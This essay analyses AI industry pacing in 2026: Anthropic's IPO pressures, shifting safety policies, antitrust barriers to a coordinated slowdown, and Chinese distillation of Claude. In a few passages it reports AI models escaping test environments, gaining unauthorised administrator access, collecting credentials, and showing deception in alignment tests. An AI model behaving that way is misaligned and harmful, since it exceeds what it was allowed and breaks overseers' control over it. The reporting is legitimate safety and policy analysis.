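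Anthropic listed on 19 November at a value of around $1.5 trillion and raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that some prospective buyers had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, but lowered their estimates after a company briefing on its finances. Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, because its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes. But they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The listing is expected to make thousands of people millionaires on paper, and the founders' combined stake is worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Recruits who take shares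 as pay therefore have a personal interest in growth, whatever they think about safety.

Government contracts bring in much less. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, barely 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The government's goodwill probably matters more to these companies than the money, because the government can block a model's release and wants American companies to stay ahead.

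Short leads make all these pressures stronger. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, so a six-week delay can use up much of a lead. A delay may also compound, because a company that postpones one model also postpones the tools it would use to build the next. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that each Claude helps build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Claude's share of the company's code contributions had risen above 90% by September. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In the same document, Anthropic tells investors that AI building AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

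### What makes companies careful?

Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* covers Anthropic's warning that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that its insurance might not be enough. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent harms that a court can trace to it and that it can afford to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it cannot lose more than it has.

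Security failures have also changed what companies do. A contractor's test environment accidentally gave Anthropic's models access to the internet, and four of them got into real outside systems without permission. One gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the environment's set-up and found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight, but it suspended some hacking tests and some of its riskier training exercises. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it also warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Because a careful company can still suffer for a rival's mistake, each company has an interest in its rivals' safety but less to gain from its own.

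Big customers can demand reliability. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and losing even one over a security breach would hurt the company. But stricter enforcement of its own rules would cost Anthropic sales. It estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in that period came from accounts it later found to be breaking those rules.

Employees can embarrass a company by resigning. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the post announcing it, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei's September essay. But a resignation also leaves the company with one fewer employee worried about safety, so the threat to leave may restrain it more than the departure does.

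The government both encourages and restrains speed. The Trump administration delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Companies therefore have reason to expect the government to step in over a particular dangerous model, but little reason to expect it to help them slow down overall.

The last restraint is what the leaders believe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The founders' voting control would let them do so against shareholders' wishes, and Anthropic warned investors that its leaders might put its mission ahead of profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will appoint most of the board, though thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. So a lot depends on the judgement of the seven founders, who gain financially as the company grows. They have pledged 80%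 of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal stake in growth, but the company still has an incentive to grow.

### What did companies do when speed and safety collided?

In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through its Glasswing programme so that they could repair their systems first. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to the personal blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but outsiders can't tell how much those sales would have been worth. The partners could test the model themselves, and anyone could see that the public could not buy it. Anthropic expected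 many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction gave defenders time but did little to stop the capability from spreading in the long run.

The delay to pretraining is a more direct test of Amodei's argument for slowing down. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, and Amodei promised to wait longer if safety and security were not good enough by then. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. It says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

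Anthropic lost no immediate sales from the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic would lose revenue later, if the next model arrives six weeks late. It takes in nearly $8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter rate, but a delay puts at risk only the extra growth that the new model would have brought. Embedded evaluators could check whether the training run has begun. Anthropic's prospectus, which discloses a delay of more than a month, is also some evidence, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

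Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days, while researchers examine a newly trained model that advances its capabilities, before using that model to help develop stronger ones. It would give up as much as two weeks of faster research for each such model. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as an initial legal requirement, and only staff and embedded evaluators could confirm it because it happens inside the company. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards and restricted the internal use of another. Outsiders have even less information about those decisions.

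Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had no new flagship until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although PYMNTS notes that it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October. The tests were internal, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the results. But OpenAI was trying to win back customers, so it had little commercial reason to invent a fault in its own product.

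Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone can confirm the releases, but only Google knows whether the schedule reduced the time it spent on testing. The pace alone doesn't show that it did, because Google could have developed the models in parallel and tested each one for months.

Anthropic did something similar in September, the month in which Amodei called for slower progress. It released Claude Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). His proposal allows training and sales to continue, so the release did not contradict it. But the release shows how little companies have given up so far by holding back. The 2026 delays lasted weeks, and the companies that made them kept selling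 strong models throughout.

### What do safety policies promise if a rival doesn't wait?

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

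An appendix makes some promises conditional on what competitors do. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
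| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promised delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out |

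The last situation is the most worrying, and with leads of a few months it may also be the most common. The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a company with a two-month lead would have to spend at most two months containing the risk. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case like this, in which Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value every day. Over two months that would be about $120 billion, or 8% of its value at listing. The daily figure is a guess, but it gives an idea of the pressure on anyone deciding whether the evidence of danger is strong enough.

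Other companies wrote similar conditions into their policies earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must still be more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year, whether the company adopts the framework's measures depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

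These clauses reflect the same incentive as the stag hunt. They can discourage cheating, because a company that drops its safeguards cannot count on its rivals to keep theirs. But a single careless company could lead others across the industry to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the offender limits how far it would relax its own, although being safer than a reckless company is not a high standard. The clauses also require companies to judge the safeguards on each other's private models, and a worried executive could easily mistake secrecy for carelessness.

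Critics object to how Anthropic changed its promise as well as to the new terms. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already found in May 2025 that Anthropic released a model without first defining the next level of safeguards in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic answered, accurately, that a 2024 revision had replaced that commitment. This shows why rivals would hesitate to rely on a promise that the company making it can revise.

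### Must a careful company stay at the frontier?

Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that a developer can change an industry only from inside it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its good practices attract researchers whom rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also says in its scaling policy that a responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped while others continued.

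Some evidence supports him. Other leading companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But companies can also copy weaker practices. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, thezvi asked why anyone else should make one.

The main objection to a careful company working at the frontier is that it speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei concedes that a leading company can influence others more but "also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, he says it held back the first Claude for about six months, according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Claude came out, so the delay was a real sacrifice but did not prevent the race.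 thezvi points out that Amodei also thinks a company can lead on safety from second place. This seems to me harder to answer, since a company that only needs to stay close has less reason to release the strongest model. Amodei answers that a company has less influence from behind. Nobody has measured how much less, or how much the leader speeds up the field.

Others see calls for regulation as a way to protect the companies that already lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports the view that the rules large AI firms propose amount to self-regulation. The firms do have a motive, because they face cheaper competitors and compulsory audits would weigh most heavily on companies with little revenue. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In reply, Anthropic asks regulators to spare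 smaller developers unnecessary burdens, a point that Lawfare says Amodei makes repeatedly. He also wants regulators to be able to block training at companies like his own, and opposes using new rules to weaken existing liability. Such a law would burden Anthropic too, which counts against the charge that it seeks rules for its own benefit. The law could still protect the leaders from new competitors at the frontier, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays for the audits.

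A third criticism is that outsiders cannot audit a company's self-declared pause. A developer could announce a pause when a chip shortage or missed schedule would have delayed it anyway, and Anthropic announced its own around the time of its share sale. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who could check a company's training as well as its finished models. thezvi doubts that they have enough access yet. Even with full access, evaluators could confirm that a training run had not started but might struggle to show that it would otherwise have started in November. Companies could make that easier by giving evaluators their training schedules before knowing whether they will want credit for a delay.

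## Can American companies lawfully agree to slow down together?

A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone could ask its rivals to slow down with it, but in the United States such an agreement might break antitrust law, which protects competition. The law is especially strict about deals in which rivals promise to produce less or release products later. American developers nevertheless discussed such a deal in public for much of 2026.

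### From a conditional offer to a public plan

Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic ended a June essay on recursive self-improvement by saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Those companies would have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Nobody could yet verify such a pause, so the offer did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

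The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. In it, the employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the signatures, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

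Senior signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios.

In January, Dario Amodei considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. On 12 September, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately took the first step on its own.

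The legal problem arises in the second step, when competitors would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

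Dario Amodei's main rivals replied within hours. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, a developer could keep using its strongest model internally to build the next one.

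Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, replied that companies were already free to slow down. Sacks was right that the law lets any company delay its own product. But the July signers had written of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", so the freedom to slow down on their own was of little use to them.

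### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They hold a few kinds of agreement illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are usually *per se* illegal too.

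Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that none of them would release a stronger model before March. Their customers would wait longer for a better product, and no company would have to worry about losing customers to a rival that released sooner. If a court treated the agreement as an ordinary output limit, the companies could not defend it by showing that they had used the time to prevent an accident.

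Even the rule of reason might not help them, because it weighs benefits to competition, and safety is not obviously one. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the dangers are catastrophic and would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. A pause that began only when a model failed a safety test would also be much narrower than the engineers' ban. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a pause could lead to years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' losses.

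The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the slowdown. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody finds a fix. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

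A plaintiff would use the same promises, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold to prove an illegal agreement. Antitrust law gets in the way most when the companies have the strongest reasons to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by cheating even if the others slow down, so they need penalties, which carry the greatest legal risk. In a stag hunt, each company prefers to slow down if the others do, so it needs only good evidence that they are slowing down, and separate public disclosures could provide that lawfully.

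There are good reasons for antitrust law to restrict such agreements. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to the familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else.

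A slowdown that covered only the leaders would help the companies behind them catch up, which a cartel normally wouldn't want. It would also give the leaders a reason to want the government to restrict everyone else too. A sincere company and a self-interested one could therefore make the same proposal, so it makes more sense to judge the terms than the motives. An agreement that applied only to the most capable models, expired on a fixed date and let outsiders see its terms would be hard to use for ordinary collusion.

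### Which lawful routes are open?

Companies can already do some safety research together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation, but only of models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this restriction. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research some protection. Courts judge such research under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies could develop a common test for deceptive behaviour with fairly little legal risk, but would take on much more risk if they also promised not to release any model that failed it.

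On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies are to meet regularly to develop common standards. Each is also to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

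None of the reported commitments limits how fast anyone may develop AI, which may be why Huang could sign despite his dissent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and cannot suspend the Sherman Act. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse price-fixing by oil companies.

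The antitrust agencies could clarify what they would tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. New guidelines could describe the kinds of safety pause that the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter* on a specific plan, which explains how the department would apply the law to that plan. The agencies can issue guidelines and letters without Congress, but they cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

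An exemption would need a new law. Felstead suggests amending the joint-research act to permit output limits that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. That model would suit Amodei's "safety conversations" quite well, but it might not cover an agreement to delay training.

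PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubt that the largest developers should get protection from antitrust law. Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, but wants a narrow mechanism for safety and thinks new guidelines would help. Even with guidelines, private plaintiffs could still sue the companies. An exemption would remove that risk, but it would not require any company to slow down.

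Companies may also lobby together. Courts have long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition. This protection doesn't cover a private deal to slow down while they wait for an answer. The government can also refuse. Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

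A government mandate would solve most of the legal problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate.

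In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal requirements for testing, regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Amodei's November essay also proposed limits on speed. The July statement won some support in Congress. Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey congressman, called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass a law requiring pauses, and Trump's opposition has probably made one less likely.

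### Commitments that each company makes alone

Embedded evaluators are the most important measure that companies have adopted without a law or a contract between them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised separately to admit them, so either company can keep its promise even if the other breaks its own. The evaluators are meant to report incidents, help assess models during training, and check whether a company follows the training and deployment practices it describes. Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work at Anthropic.

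Critics question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR, the non-profit that Amodei gave as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. But some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Such ties give a rival company, and especially a foreign government, a reason not to rely on an evaluator, though they don't show that it has softened a report. Evaluators would be easier to trust if a public body chose and paid them.

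Evaluators can also create legal risk if companies rely on them too heavily. Suppose METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company promised METR that it would pause whenever either company's model failed a test. This arrangement would closely resemble Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor scheme, even if the companies never signed a contract with each other. Evaluators who only publish their findings create less legal risk, and their reports could still reassure a rival willing to slow down.

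### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. It accuses the four companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which the plaintiffs say reduces the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order.

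The plaintiffs' case rests on executives' public statements and press reports, and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, they also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They argue that if Amodei thought the talks needed an exemption, the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

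The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

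The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Altman and Musk both endorsed pacing, but neither named a speed, a date or a model to delay, and Musk expected research to continue at full speed. Executives can share an opinion without making a deal. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed, even though the companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. Lehane's remark could help the plaintiffs more, because several weeks of work between rivals may have left records that a court could order the companies to hand over. The companies would be in a much better position if those records cover only test methods and security than if they cover release dates.

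The court's reported decisions so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by mid-November the judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether one would be legal.

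In November, four non-profit groups sued the same companies and Meta for the opposite reason. They asked a California court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, arguing that the companies endanger the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order would slow all five at once without an agreement between them, although granting it would be an extreme step for a judge.

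### How much could an American agreement achieve?

The companies at the frontier are American, so an agreement among them would cover the most important developers. It could remove much of the pressure from leads of only a few months. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and the time it gained would depend on how quickly they could catch up.

An agreement would also have to cover more than releases. If companies followed Musk's suggestion and withheld only their releases, their internal models could keep improving while the public saw no progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, longer secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, so a promise to delay releases could make the race harder to stop unless evaluators also reported on training and on how companies use their unreleased models.

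So far, the public agreement has changed companies' willingness to be inspected more than their pace. Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to evaluators, and six companies accepted outside auditors. But Google, whose AI chief had backed Amodei, released four models in seven weeks. The delays of autumn 2026 have other explanations. OpenAI shelved a model that failed the company's own tests, and Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. There is no public evidence that either decision depended on a rival's promise.

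The lawsuit makes the effect of coordination harder to measure. A company that delays a model because its rivals have agreed to do the same now has a strong legal reason to say it decided alone, which is also what a company that really did decide alone would say.

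## How do advances made in the United States reach other countries?

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and, facing less wind, keeps pace with much less effort. Chinese developers get some of this advantage from copying that American companies try to prevent, and some from what those companies publish or sell.

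### Ideas, people and theft

Advances spread most easily through published research. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read. If a company stops publishing, rivals can still learn from its products which approaches work. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model four months after OpenAI announced o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Any developer could see from OpenAI's announcement that the approach was worth trying, though the timing doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied o1.

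Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay high prices for new training data and for automatically scored practice tasks. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers some months later, at much lower prices. A frontier developer could prevent this by paying for exclusive use.

Researchers who change jobs take know-how that never appears in a paper. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Companies can try to keep such people by paying them more, and governments can use visas to influence where they work. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months of work their know-how saves a new employer.

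Theft is also hard to measure. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be far more valuable, since the thief would get the finished model at once. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that American companies are far from secure against a determined government. If so, China could obtain a superhuman AI almost as soon as an American company built one. Companies can improve their security without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic is trying to do with its restricted computing clusters.

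### How much do Chinese developers gain from distillation?

The reasoning a model writes out before answering is the most useful material for distillation, because a weaker model can learn the method from it as well as the answer.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on coding. DeepSeek made only 150,000, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*.

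Anthropic's later cases were much larger. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. By September it was attributing more than 151 million to Alibaba between May and July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The operation reported in September used about 3,500 accounts, averaging about 43,000 exchanges each, and a single fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic used that prompt to link the accounts. It also accused Moonshot of passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi.

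Two days before that report, the FBI and two other US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. China's Commerce Ministry replied that such charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that it is common, and developers regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude through false accounts. It has asked Congress to make clear that this is illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt.

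The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried, but not how much it learned. On past trends, a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American companies about 13 months ahead, and IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. If every month of lead takes the same proportional increase in compute, halving the lead would help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips, since four is the square root of 16. The evidence for the estimate is thin, and some of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which is now an old model.

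Distillation also doesn't explain everything. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in summer 2026, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agreed that copying from Claude explained some of the results but nowhere near all of them, and gave more weight to the model's size, since K3 was the largest open model so far.

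American companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the actions the model takes, and a rival can check the code by running it. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. A company could prevent almost all distillation of its best model by selling it only to vetted customers, but it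 would lose much of its revenue.

### What happens when a developer publishes its weights?

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta published its weights in 2024. American companies still publish weights, but their strongest open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was already well ahead of it. The best Chinese developers can therefore learn little from Ergo, though it could help weaker developers elsewhere.

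American advances increasingly reach other countries through Chinese open-weight models. When a Chinese developer learns from a closed American model and publishes the weights of its own model, anyone can use part of what the American company tried to keep private. Users can also remove any safeguards the developer built in.

The spread of hacking skills shows how quickly this can happen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the Chinese developer Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity index in October 2026, against 165 for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

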